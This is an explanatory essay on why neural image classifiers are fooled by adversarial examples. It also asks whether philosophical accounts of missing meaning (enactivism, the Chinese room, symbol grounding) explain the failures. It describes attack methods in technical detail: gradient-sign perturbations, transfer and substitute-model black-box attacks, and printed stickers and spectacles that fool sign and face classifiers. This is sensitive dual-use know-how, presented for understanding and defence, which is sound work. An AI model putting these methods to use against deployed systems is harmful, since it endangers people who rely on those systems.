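# Why neural networks are fooled by adversarial examples, and whether missing meaning explains it

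## What adversarial examples are, and two senses in which an input can mean something

An adversarial example is an input that someone has made or chosen so that a machine learning model gives an answer people judge plainly wrong. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which give each picture a label from a fixed set, such as "panda" or "stop sign". Someone alters a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, and a network that labelled the original correctly gives the altered copy a different label, often with high confidence. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, judged that most machine learning classifiers of the time were highly vulnerable to such changes.

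Attacks of this kind are older than the deep neural networks that made them famous. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work on fooling email spam filters and lists several simpler methods, including decision trees, that fail in the same way. Engineers mostly treat the failures as a security problem. Some philosophers and AI researchers go further and conclude that a system that can be so wrong about a picture never understood anything about what the picture meant. To judge that conclusion, we need to know what a classifier does with a picture and what "meant" is supposed to cover.

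### How an image classifier works

A classifier receives a picture only as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a greyscale image supplies one number, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and each pixel of a colour image supplies three, for red, green and blue. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers use for small experiments, is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels is 196,608 numbers.

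The list then passes through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to each result (a common choice replaces every negative number with zero). The results become the input to the next layer. At the end stands one raw score for each label, the logit. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the logits as *z*, and a function named softmax turns them into numbers that look like probabilities:

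$$\text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{z_j}}$$

Here *m* is the number of labels. The outputs each lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The classifier's answer is the label with the largest output, and researchers who report a network's "confidence" usually mean that output. For three labels with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives outputs of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the first logit rises from 2 to 5 and the others stay the same, the first output rises to about 98%. A moderate change in the logits can therefore turn a doubtful answer into a nearly certain one.

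The list of labels is fixed before training. MNIST has ten, one per digit. ImageNet, the large photograph collection behind most of the famous examples, has 1,000 in its standard version. Since the outputs must add up to 1, the network divides its confidence among those labels for any picture, unless its designers included a label for "none of these". High confidence therefore means that one label scored far above the others. It does not measure how much the picture resembles a typical member of the class.

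The weights come from training. Engineers show the network many labelled pictures and compute a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. They then use the gradient of the loss to nudge each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this many times. An attacker can use the same calculation to change the picture instead, holding the weights fixed and nudging each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Most attacks on classifiers start from this method.

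### The formal definition

Let *x* be an ordinary picture that the classifier labels correctly. An adversarial example made from it has the form

$$x' = x + \eta, \qquad \|\eta\| \le \varepsilon$$

where η is the perturbation, the list of changes to the pixels, and ε is the largest size the perturbation may have. The classifier must give *x'* a wrong label. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label in advance; in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. Researchers set ε low enough that a person would give *x'* the same label as *x*.

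The double bars stand for a measure of size, and the choice of measure affects which perturbations are allowed. The L∞ size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number in the list, so an L∞ limit of ε lets the attacker change every pixel at once by up to ε. The L2 size is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It can stay small when many pixels change slightly or when a few pixels change a lot.

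The two measures can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. In a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels, turning one pixel from black to white has a size of 1 under both L∞ and L2. Shifting all 65,536 pixels by 0.01 has an L∞ size of 0.01 but an L2 size of 2.56. A person looking for the white pixel would see it at once, but would probably never see the overall shift. Carlini and Wagner accept that no such measure matches human judgements of similarity perfectly, and they use the standard ones largely because earlier work did.

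So ε stands in for the condition that people see no relevant difference, which is harder to write down. The classifier's answer to *x'* is wrong because people, who set the labels, would still call the picture a panda, not because of anything in the numbers themselves.

### The discovery in 2013

The modern study of the subject begins with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They thought it natural to expect that a network which recognises objects well would not change its answer when a picture changes imperceptibly, since such a change cannot turn one kind of object into another, and they looked for counterexamples. For a picture *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest perturbation *r*, measured by the L2 norm, that would make the network label *x + r* as *l* while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.

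Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of *r* and the network's loss for the label *l*, and searched for a weighting at which the network just switched to the wrong label. This worked for every network they studied and every picture they tried. AlexNet, a well-known network, labelled every photograph in one set altered to fool it as "ostrich". Across 64 examples, the root mean squared change per pixel averaged 0.006508. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that is less than two of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file. They drew the examples at random and did not pick out the more striking ones afterwards.

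The MNIST digits needed larger changes, around 0.06 on the same scale, to bring a network's accuracy down to zero. The direction of these changes mattered far more than their size. When Szegedy and colleagues added much larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, people could hardly read the digits, but the network still labelled about half of them correctly.

They were most surprised that the examples also fooled other networks, because one would expect the smallest perturbation that fools a particular network to depend on accidents of its training, such as the random starting weights. To test this, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three networks, A, B and C. A and B were trained on the same half but had layers of different sizes. C had the same design as A but was trained on the other half. The team then altered the test digits to fool A and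 showed the altered digits to all three networks. The table gives the share of digits that each network got wrong.

| Change to the test digits | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made to fool A, average size 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same changes enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

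All three networks got about 2% of the unaltered digits wrong, so random noise of these sizes made almost no difference. At their original size, the changes made for A had a modest effect on C, raising its error rate to 5.9%, and I wouldn't conclude much from that row alone. But enlarging the same changes to 0.1 raised C's error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size.

 Transfer also ran in the other direction: enlarged changes made for C led A to get 27% of the digits wrong and B 50%.

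Adversarial examples made for one network often also fool other networks, but how often depends on the pair of networks and the size of the change. In a companion experiment, changes made for a simple classifier with no hidden layers raised the error rates of two deeper networks from 0% to only 2% and 3.9%.

Transfer can let an attacker fool a model without access to its weights. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes how the attacker can send the model chosen inputs, record the labels it returns, train a substitute on those labels, and build adversarial examples against the substitute. These examples very often fool the original model too. Transfer also matters to the dispute about meaning. If networks with different designs and different training pictures share their mistakes, the mistakes are not just quirks of one badly trained system, and any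 explanation has to account for what the networks have in common.

### The panda, the stop sign and the spectacles

The picture that most people associate with the subject comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They began with a photograph that GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, kept only its sign for each number in the list (up or down), and moved every number by the same small amount in that direction:

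$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *J* is the loss, θ the network's weights and *y* the correct label. The method takes a single step instead of the long search used in 2013. With ε = 0.007, GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the pattern of changes alone, which looks like coloured static, "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

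The network labeled the original correctly with fairly low confidence, then mislabeled the altered copy with far higher confidence. An ε of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record. Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, adds that the team's change to the more precise numbers inside the computer did not alter the 8-bit version of the picture at all. The same method also worked on MNIST digits, where it led one network to mislabel 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. That test used a much larger ε of 0.25, which still left the digits easy for people to read.

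Other teams soon showed that the attacks could work on physical objects. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial pictures and found that they could still fool a classifier through a phone camera. In 2016 Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned spectacle frames that kept face-recognition networks from correctly identifying three wearers at least 80% of the time. When one of the men wore another pair, a network identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

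The stop sign is often cited as a warning about self-driving cars, which goes beyond what the experiment showed. Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifiers themselves, and these classifiers worked on cropped pictures of signs. A car also needs a detector to find the sign in a whole street scene, and one reply stated its finding in its title: *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues, however, reported that they had already extended their method to a detector. The stickers and the spectacles are also plainly visible. They count as adversarial because people still read "stop" or recognise the wearer, not because the change falls under some small ε.

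A related failure doesn't require an ordinary photograph as a starting point. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced fooling images, which people see as noise or abstract patterns but which networks labelled as familiar objects with confidence as high as 99.99%.

### Content and significance

Hardly anyone disputes these results, but people disagree about whether they have anything to do with meaning. Someone who says an image "means nothing" to a network may have either of two things in mind.

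The content of a state or output is what it is about, and so what would make it correct or mistaken. A smoke alarm's beep has content because it is about smoke. The beep is correct if toast is burning in the kitchen, and a false alarm if steam from the shower set it off. The bang of a door in the wind has no content, because it can't be correct or mistaken about anything.

Now suppose the house does catch fire. The beep is correct, but the fire still does not matter to the alarm, which has no needs and no stake in the outcome, even though the fire will destroy it. For a mouse behind the kitchen wall, the same smoke is a threat, because the mouse has a life to lose. The smoke has significance for the mouse but not for the alarm. Significance is the way something matters to a system that has needs or concerns of its own. Froese and Taguchi (2019), in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*,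 connect this sort of meaning with the precariousness of living things, which stop existing unless they keep acting to maintain themselves.

The alarm example shows that content can be present without significance, so answering one complaint about neural networks may not answer the other. Showing that the output "gibbon" is about gibbons does not show that anything matters to the network. A robot that had to keep its own battery charged might, on some accounts, begin to have a stake in the world, but this alone would not settle what its label "gibbon" was about.

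Saying that the network made a mistake about the panda assumes that its answer is about the animal in the picture. Someone who thinks the output has no content must attribute the mistake to the people who read the label, or describe what went wrong in some other way.

The smoke alarm has no needs and no understanding of fire, but knowing this wouldn't help anyone stop steam from setting it off. The useful explanation is that its sensor reacts to fine particles in the air and can't distinguish water droplets from smoke. Similarly, pictures may mean nothing to classifiers, in one or both senses, and this may not help explain why they fail. But the comparison could mislead if recognising a panda reliably requires something that detecting smoke does not.

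There are five views on that question. The first is that networks are fooled because nothing matters to them, so they have no stake in telling a real difference from an irrelevant one. The second is that they lack understanding. On this view, the network has learned to produce the word "panda" without any connection between the word and pandas, which is a form of what philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. Many machine learning researchers think the mathematics of classifiers is enough to explain the errors, since many tiny changes to the pixels can add up to a large change in a logit. Others argue that the networks respond to real patterns in the pictures that help predict the labels but that people cannot see. The fifth view is that a network's outputs have content, and so can be genuinely mistaken, but that something outside the network fixes that content, such as its training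 or how people use it.

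## The view that networks are fooled because nothing matters to them

This view grew out of an argument about relevance that is decades older than adversarial examples. Most early AI programs stored knowledge as a list of explicit facts and applied rules to them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1972 book, later revised as *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), that such programs fell short of human intelligence because they lacked the experience of living in the world that makes some facts stand out to people more than others.

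His complaint is close to what researchers call the frame problem. Suppose a household robot carries a cup of tea upstairs. The cup and the tea move, but the colour of the kitchen walls stays the same. A person never thinks about the walls. A program that works from a list of facts needs a way to tell which ones the action affects, because checking the whole list would take far too long. In its narrow form, the problem is how to express this in logic without a separate statement for everything that stays the same. Philosophers then generalised it. Any fact the robot has stored might bear on what it should do next (the tea is hot, the stairs are wet, someone is asleep), so it needs a way to find the relevant facts without searching through all of them. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) treats this as the central problem and uses "meaning" and "relevance" interchangeably.

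Dreyfus's answer was that people don't solve this problem, because they never start from a neutral list. They are already in the middle of doing something, and their bodies, skills and needs make the wet stairs stand out. In his chapter *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, he found it ironic that computers excelled at logic, which people had thought uniquely human, but struggled with abilities that people share with animals, such as pattern recognition. Deep networks now label ordinary photographs very well, which weakens that example. But when a network takes a panda for a gibbon after an invisible change to the image, Dreyfus can seem to have been right after all.

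John Haugeland, another philosopher, said that computers don't give a damn. According to Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, he was thinking of guilt, shame and embarrassment. Some of what people say makes sense only to someone who could feel these emotions. For example, a translator putting an embarrassing story into German has to see what is embarrassing about it. Recognising a panda doesn't require feeling shame, so Haugeland's remark applies to image classifiers only if there is a more basic way of giving a damn, which a mouse or even a bacterium might have.

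### Why things matter to an organism

In the 1960s, the philosopher Hans Jonas contrasted the way organisms exist with the way stones do. A stone goes on existing without doing anything, but an organism has to keep taking in matter and energy to repair and replace its parts, or it dies. Jonas called this "needful freedom", because the organism maintains a form of its own but depends on its surroundings for the means. Froese and Taguchi take from him the idea that an organism is concerned with what it does because its existence is its own doing. *Life is precious because it is precarious* (Froese, 2017) connects this concern to death, arguing that life matters to an individual because it must constantly create the conditions of its own existence, and nothing could replace it.

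Enactive cognitive science, a school that began in the early 1990s, built a theory of mind on this idea. Its members hold that perceiving and thinking are ways an organism deals with its surroundings, and most of them reject explanations that rely on pictures of the world inside the head. Kiverstein and colleagues define the theory's two main terms. A system is autonomous if it consists of processes that each enable, and depend on, at least one other process in the system. In a living cell, the membrane keeps the chemicals together so they can react, and the reactions produce the membrane. A system is precarious if each of its processes would break down without the others.

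Self-production is all-or-nothing, since a cell either still exists or doesn't, and a cell that reacted only once self-production had failed would react too late. Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added a further condition, adaptivity, in 2005. When an adaptive system nears the limit of what it can survive, it can detect whether it is moving towards that limit or away from it, and it acts to turn movement towards the limit into movement away. The standard example is a bacterium that swims towards chemicals it can use as food and away from those that would harm it. A complete chemical description of a sugar molecule need not mention food, because the sugar is food only in relation to what the bacterium needs. When an organism responds to its surroundings according to what is good or bad for it, enactivists call this sense-making.

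Not everyone who studies self-producing systems agrees that bacteria have values. *Living systems* compares the enactive approach with the older work of the biologist Humberto Maturana, and asks why living things should be described in terms of purpose and value, which scientists normally avoid when they describe nature. If a bacterium's "concern" is only a convenient way for observers to describe its chemistry, then significance does not distinguish bacteria from networks. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that the difference between good and bad is built into the organism's organisation and does not depend on an observer.

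Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, turned this biology into requirements for machines. They read the frame problem, Searle's Chinese room and several other objections to AI as versions of one question: how to design a system so that features of the world are significant from its own perspective, not only from the designer's. They consider a closed loop between sensors and motors, such as a robot body can provide, necessary but not sufficient, and they cite Dreyfus's later verdict that even the robotics inspired by his criticisms had been a "failure". In their view, the system must also produce and maintain itself, and be adaptive.

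An image classifier falls far short of this. It does not act, and it continues to exist as weights on a disk whatever labels it gives. But Froese and Ziemke were mainly asking how AI could help scientists understand natural minds. They allow that the limitation might not matter to an engineer, though they expect that understanding living things better would help people build more robust and flexible machines.

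### From missing significance to a wrong label

Froese and Taguchi brought deep networks into the argument in 2019, when they wrote that such networks do not fundamentally address the problem of meaning. Just before turning to the classic statements of the problem, they cite the paper that introduced the panda example and a review by Yuille and Liu of what deep networks have done for vision. Citing the examples there commits them only to the view that deep networks have not solved the old problem, not to the claim that the absence of meaning produces the errors.

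In an interview, Eurozine's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland drew a distinction that shows how those two claims differ. He had tried to explain why the language programs of his day failed, whereas Searle argued with the Chinese room that the same programs would have understood nothing even if they had worked well. An argument like Searle's cannot explain an adversarial example, because it would apply equally to a network that was never fooled. To explain why a network misclassifies the panda, an enactivist needs an argument like Haugeland's, in which the missing concern leads to the failure.

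Here is one way to set out such an argument, with a note of where each step comes from.

1. Things are significant for living beings because their existence is precarious. Froese and Taguchi state this and credit it to the enactive approach.
2. Nothing is significant for an image classifier. This step is a reconstruction. It applies the requirements of Froese and Ziemke to a system that plainly does not meet them.
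3. Any two things resemble each other in countless ways, and an agent's needs and goals filter out the similarities that are relevant. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, state this and credit it to Dreyfus.
4. A classifier has no needs to act as a filter, so its training can settle on any similarity that helps predict the labels, including ones that would never matter to a living thing. This step is a reconstruction.
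5. An adversarial perturbation changes similarities of that kind and leaves the rest of the picture alone. This step is also a reconstruction.
6. Therefore small perturbations fool classifiers because nothing matters to them. This conclusion is a reconstruction too.

The argument depends mostly on its third and fourth steps. Photographs of pandas share many features, such as black eye patches, a bulky body, bamboo, fine-grained fur, and perhaps some regularity in how cameras record them all. A leopard that hunts panda cubs can use only a few of these features, and it goes hungry if it tracks the wrong ones. Training rewards a classifier equally for using any of them, as long as it gets the label right. The argument thus proposes a way that concern could affect vision, which makes it much more specific than the complaint that networks don't care.

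### Whether self-maintenance is enough for meaning

Froese and Taguchi go further than most enactivists, because they doubt that self-maintenance is enough for meaning even in animals. Suppose the universe is deterministic, so that its state at one moment fixes everything that happens later. Then the bacterium was always going to swim towards the sugar, and its swimming is no more its own doing than the movement of a bather pushed about by waves, an example Froese and Taguchi use. The bacterium's molecules would have moved in the same way whatever the sugar meant to it. Froese and Taguchi call this the impotence of subjectivity and consider it an unacceptable consequence for a scientific account of meaning.

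Froese and Taguchi sort the available theories by what each does to our picture of nature. One strategy, "nature++", adds mental representations to it. Another, "nature==", identifies the mind with the joint activity of brain, body and world. Their own proposal, "nature--", removes the assumption that nature is fully determined. They suggest that this leaves room for what things mean to an organism to affect what it does. It would also mean that nobody could predict a living thing's behaviour completely, however much they knew about it. Froese and Taguchi propose a test modelled on the two-slit experiment in quantum physics, in which an organism passes through one of two identical openings in a wall. They predict that nobody could know in advance which opening it will choose on a given trial, however much information they had.

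One of the paper's two reviewers agreed that a step like this was necessary but objected to calling it small. Froese and Taguchi added a footnote acknowledging that it has profound implications. The other reviewer imagined an artificial agent whose decisions depend on quantum indeterminacy but which still does not grasp what its actions mean. Froese and Taguchi replied that this shows only that indeterminacy is not sufficient, and repeated that it is necessary. The same reviewer also imagined someone who cannot avoid acting as they do but knows perfectly well why they do it. Froese and Taguchi answered that an unavoidable movement is not really an action.

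That answer will not persuade anyone who thinks that determinism and agency are compatible, as many philosophers do. On their view, the bacterium's need makes a difference in the ordinary sense that the bacterium would have swum elsewhere if it had needed something else. But Froese and Taguchi want meaning to make a difference beyond the one the physical causes make.

The weaker demand seems to give the enactivist a better explanation of adversarial examples. If needs shaped the leopard's eyes and brain through ordinary causes, its vision might be more reliable, and the third step of the argument can hold. But if meaning acts only through gaps in the physical explanation, it makes behaviour harder to predict, which does not help in telling a panda from a gibbon.

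Froese's later irruption theory makes this difficulty greater. *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction* lists its three axioms: an agent's motivations make a difference to the material basis of its behaviour; nobody can measure how they do so; and that material basis does not fully determine the behaviour. According to *Irruption Theory*, behaviour that involves motivation could not be completely described in material terms. Such a theory can predict that animals will be somewhat unpredictable, but its second axiom prevents it from tracing a particular success in recognising something to a particular concern.

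The reviewer who raised the quantum agent also said that Froese and Taguchi had conflated several problems. The symbol grounding problem asks how a system's symbols could mean something to the system itself, the Chinese room concerns whether machines understand at all, and the frame problem is about limiting what a system has to consider. The reviewer added that researchers regard the formal version of the frame problem as more or less solved. Froese and Taguchi revised the text to call these "more specific" problems within an overarching problem of meaning, and to clarify that they meant generalisations of the frame problem rather than the formal version. They declined to restrict "meaning" to semantic content because one could instead define it in terms of relevance.

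The reply deals with the formal frame problem, but it asserts the unity that the reviewer questioned. The panda's wrong label is a failure of content, since "gibbon" is false of the animal in the picture. The robot that cannot tell which facts bear on its tea has a problem with relevance, and the enactive account of organisms is about significance. Anyone who treats these as one problem can take a wrong label as evidence that nothing matters to the network, but that connection needs an argument.

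### A constant lack and varying failures

No image classifier has any needs, yet some are far easier to fool than others. In the 2013 experiments, digits altered to fool one network had far less effect on another of the same design.

In adversarial training, engineers try to make a network harder to fool by training it on perturbed pictures with the correct labels. Communications of the ACM describes this as an attempt to force the model to ignore features that attackers have exploited. Networks trained this way are usually harder to fool with similar perturbations, but they have not acquired a metabolism or anything to lose, so a change in how much things matter to them can't explain the improvement.

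Despite this objection, the lack of concern could still be relevant. Oxygen is part of the reason houses burn, and its absence is part of the reason nothing burns on the Moon, but it cannot explain why one house burned down and the one next door did not, because both contain it. Similarly, an enactivist could say that the lack of concern explains why networks as a group make errors that living things avoid, without explaining the differences between networks. This requires the contrast between networks and living things to be real, but animals with plenty at stake are also fooled by decoys. The enactivist also has to say how concern prevents the errors, as a chemist can say what oxygen does in a fire.

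The most obvious way an organism's needs could protect it from being fooled is by filtering the patterns it relies on. Adversarial training also filters, by penalising a network for relying on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, but the penalty comes from an engineer. If a filter from outside does some of the job, then protection may depend on having the right filter, wherever it comes from. An enactivist might answer that engineers can only penalise the failures they have thought of, usually perturbations below some fixed ε, while an organism's needs expose it to the consequences of every mistake that affects its life. That is a sensible answer, and it predicts that protection supplied by engineers should remain patchy, with new weaknesses wherever they did not look. However, patchy protection might also be expected from the mathematics of high-dimensional classifiers, so finding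 it would not show that the cause is a lack of needs.

The enactivist's best reply is to give up the claim that a lack of significance causes the wrong answer, and to argue instead that it could explain why the network neither detects nor corrects the error. When GoogLeNet labels the altered panda "gibbon", engineers see a mistake, but nothing inside the network distinguishes this answer from a correct one. A mouse that mistakes a pebble for a seed finds out when it bites. Rafiee and Sutton write that a model trained on human labels gets no information about whether its output succeeds unless someone supplies an outside signal.

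This is a good observation, but Rafiee and Sutton's own analysis suggests that it combines two separate questions, whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standard it uses comes from the system itself. The table summarises their comparison of several kinds of system.

| System | Does it evaluate its own behaviour? | Where does the standard come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labels | No | The people who made the dataset |
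| Planning program | Only by checking whether it has met preset conditions | The designer |
| Control system, such as a thermostat | Yes, continuously, against a target | The designer |
| Reinforcement learning agent | Yes, over a whole course of action | The designer's reward function |
| Living organism | Yes | Its own need to maintain itself |

A thermostat, which I add to their example of control systems, detects that a room is too cold and turns on the heating without any concern for the temperature. So a system can detect and correct errors without anything mattering to it. When the classifier mislabels the panda, it most obviously lacks feedback, which engineers can supply to a machine that has no needs.

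On the enactive account of significance, the cold room is an error only for the people who set the thermostat, not for the thermostat itself. But correct results don't matter to such a system either. GoogLeNet had nothing at stake either when it labelled the original photograph "panda" or when it mislabelled the altered one.

### Building machines with something at stake

Some enactivists have tried to work out how an artificial system could have concerns of its own. Kiverstein and colleagues say that the requirement that a machine physically produce itself has proved hard to meet, and they take up an idea Di Paolo first suggested, which is to give a robot the capacity to form habits instead of a metabolism. A habit such as smoking, or drinking coffee on waking, sustains itself because performing it strengthens the bodily and neural processes that make it likely to happen again. It is also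 precarious, in the sense that it fades if the person stops. A robot with a network of such habits would have what Kiverstein and colleagues call sensorimotor autonomy, and situations would be good or bad for it depending on whether they helped sustain the habits.

They want to describe such a robot mathematically with the free energy principle, which comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Roughly, the principle is that an organism stays within the conditions it can live in by reducing the mismatch between the sensory states it expects and those it gets. A known problem is that the principle also covers two pendulums hanging from one beam, since each can count as "inferring" the motion of the other. Kiverstein and colleagues therefore focus on systems that choose between actions by their expected results, weighing the outcomes they prefer against the information they would gain. Their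 example is a simulated bacterium by Tschantz and colleagues, which learned to switch between swimming towards food and tumbling to explore.

Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that the relevance problem comes back at this point. An agent that chooses between courses of action has an open-ended range of options, and the designers of most existing models avoid the question by specifying that range in advance. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that a history of habits would narrow the range naturally. They present this as a hypothesis, and the formal models that would test it had not yet been built.

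Other enactivists doubt that the mathematics fits living things at all. Di Paolo and colleagues object that living things are shaped by their history, while a system that always returns to the same set of states retains no trace of its own. Aguilera and colleagues object that the equations require agent and environment to influence each other symmetrically, so they cannot describe an agent that regulates the relationship. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that a system could temporarily violate these assumptions and still conform to them on average. Froese is on both sides of this disagreement, since he co-wrote a 2022 paper that responds to criticisms including those in his own essay with Taguchi.

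Even if the proposal worked, such a robot could still be easy to fool. A smoker's habit sustains itself while it damages the smoker. Similarly, a zoo robot could keep up a habit of taking pandas to the gibbon enclosure, as long as nothing interrupted it. Having a stake in something gives a system a reason, so to speak, to avoid mistakes that would disrupt its habits, but misclassifying an imperceptibly altered photograph may not disrupt them.

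Rafiee and Sutton's 2026 proposal comes from closer to the mainstream of AI, since Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. They borrow an example from Goddu and colleagues about traffic lights. A system that has only watched traffic lights may predict the sequence of colours accurately, but it has nothing else to rely on when the light breaks. An agent that has learned by acting can try something and see what happens. Rafiee and Sutton build on a 2025 essay in which Silver and Sutton argued that agents should learn from data they gather themselves. Such an agent could move its head and look at the panda again, which a classifier cannot do.

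They do not claim that reinforcement learning gives a machine concerns of its own, since a designer still chooses the reward. They also say they have not turned the enactive ideas into anything testable. They leave some questions open, including whether self-maintenance for a machine would mean keeping its battery charged, keeping its hardware intact, or keeping the skills it has learned.

Hossaini's argument suggests that building such machines could be dangerous. He makes the same contrast between organisms, which use energy from their surroundings to maintain themselves, and current AI systems, which pursue only the goals people assign to them. He concludes that strong agency of the biological kind would be a more plausible and more immediate threat than a superintelligence. If he is right, giving a network something to lose in order to prevent adversarial errors would create a much larger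 problem than misclassified images.

Froese has since moved away from the view that sense-making requires a living body. *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, which he wrote with Durt and Fuchs, opposed the idea that language models such as ChatGPT understand anything. In a later preprint, *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, he notes that these models now show a command of language that enactivists had long considered impossible without a living being's perspective. He argues that either the models are sense-makers despite having no biological body, or this competence never required sense-making. He chooses the first option and proposes that language models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker.

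Both options create a problem for the argument about adversarial examples. If a system without a metabolism can make sense of things, then the fact that a classifier is not precariously alive no longer shows that nothing is significant for it, and the second step needs a new defence. If competence does not require sense-making, then the fourth step needs a new defence, because a network can evidently learn a great many relevant similarities from data without having any needs. A defender could still say that competence on ordinary inputs was never in question, and that adversarial examples reveal what such competence leaves out. But this reply depends on the claim that having needs would supply what is missing, and so far enactivists have given reasons to expect this but have not demonstrated it.

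## The view that networks are fooled because they do not understand what their labels stand for

A machine with nothing at stake might still know what a panda is, though enactivists doubt it. Many critics of AI make an argument that does not depend on needs or survival. They argue that when GoogLeNet labels a photograph "panda", it has no grasp of what the word stands for, so it is no surprise that a tiny change to the photograph can change the label to "gibbon".

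The complaint that networks do not understand their labels draws on two older arguments, John Searle's Chinese room and Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. The two lead to different conclusions about an image classifier, though people often treat them as one argument.

### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s, the AI laboratory at Yale invited Searle to speak. Researchers there had written programs that answered simple questions about short stories, such as why Jack went up the hill, and they claimed that the programs understood the stories. Searle found this claim astonishing and devised a thought experiment before he arrived. Bishop (2021) retells it in detail in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*.

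Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three piles of paper covered in Chinese characters, which he doesn't recognize as Chinese. A rule book in English tells him how to match characters across the piles by their shapes, and which ones to pass out of the room in response to the third pile. The people outside call the three piles the script, the story and the questions. To them, the rule book is the program and the characters he passes out are the answers. Eventually his answers become as good as a native speaker's, though he still understands no Chinese. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he does understand.

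Searle argues that programs are formal, which means that they handle signs by their shape, while minds have content, since thoughts are about things. He uses the room to argue that handling signs by their shape is not enough to produce content, and concludes that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and still understand nothing. Bishop adds that if someone told Searle a joke in Chinese, he might return a suitable response but would never find the joke funny.

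Searle's Chinese room thought experiment also works for an image classifier. Suppose Searle has the pixel values of a panda photograph, the weights of GoogLeNet and a calculator. He does the arithmetic and passes out a code number, which the people outside look up and read as "panda". They then hand him the pixel values of the altered photograph. He does the same calculation, and this time they read "gibbon". He understood as little the first time as the second, so his lack of understanding can't explain why only the altered photograph produced an error.

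### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a system could have meaning that does not depend on the people who read them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up one string of marks, finds only more strings, and never reaches anything that the marks stand for.

Harnad's problem resembles Searle's, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out several differences. Searle was concerned with understanding, which he left unexplained, whereas Harnad asked how symbols get their meaning, whether or not the system understands them. Harnad's argument applies only to programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, while Searle's also applies to neural networks. Harnad also thought that his problem could be solved, partly with neural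 networks.

In Harnad's proposal, a system first forms iconic representations, which preserve the shapes that objects project onto its senses and let it tell whether two things look alike. It then reduces these to categorical representations, which keep only the features that help separate members of a category from everything else. Names attached to these categories are grounded, and the system can combine them to produce other grounded names. In his example, a system that recognises horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means from the description "a horse with stripes", without having seen a zebra.

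An image classifier seems to do much of this already. It takes in pixel values from a camera, its layers pick out whatever separates one label from another, and it attaches a name to the result. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) interprets Harnad as holding that a pure neural network links names to objects but lacks the ability to combine them. On that reading, GoogLeNet's label "panda" is grounded, but GoogLeNet still mistakes the altered image of a panda for a gibbon.

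A defender of Harnad could say that grounding never guaranteed correct answers. A child who calls a fox "dog" may still have a well-grounded word for dogs. This is a fair reply, but making it means giving up the claim that a lack of grounding explains adversarial errors. The defender could instead say that the network has learned the wrong features, because a feature that an invisible change can reverse does not reliably identify pandas. That would explain the error, but a mathematician could give the same explanation without mentioning meaning.

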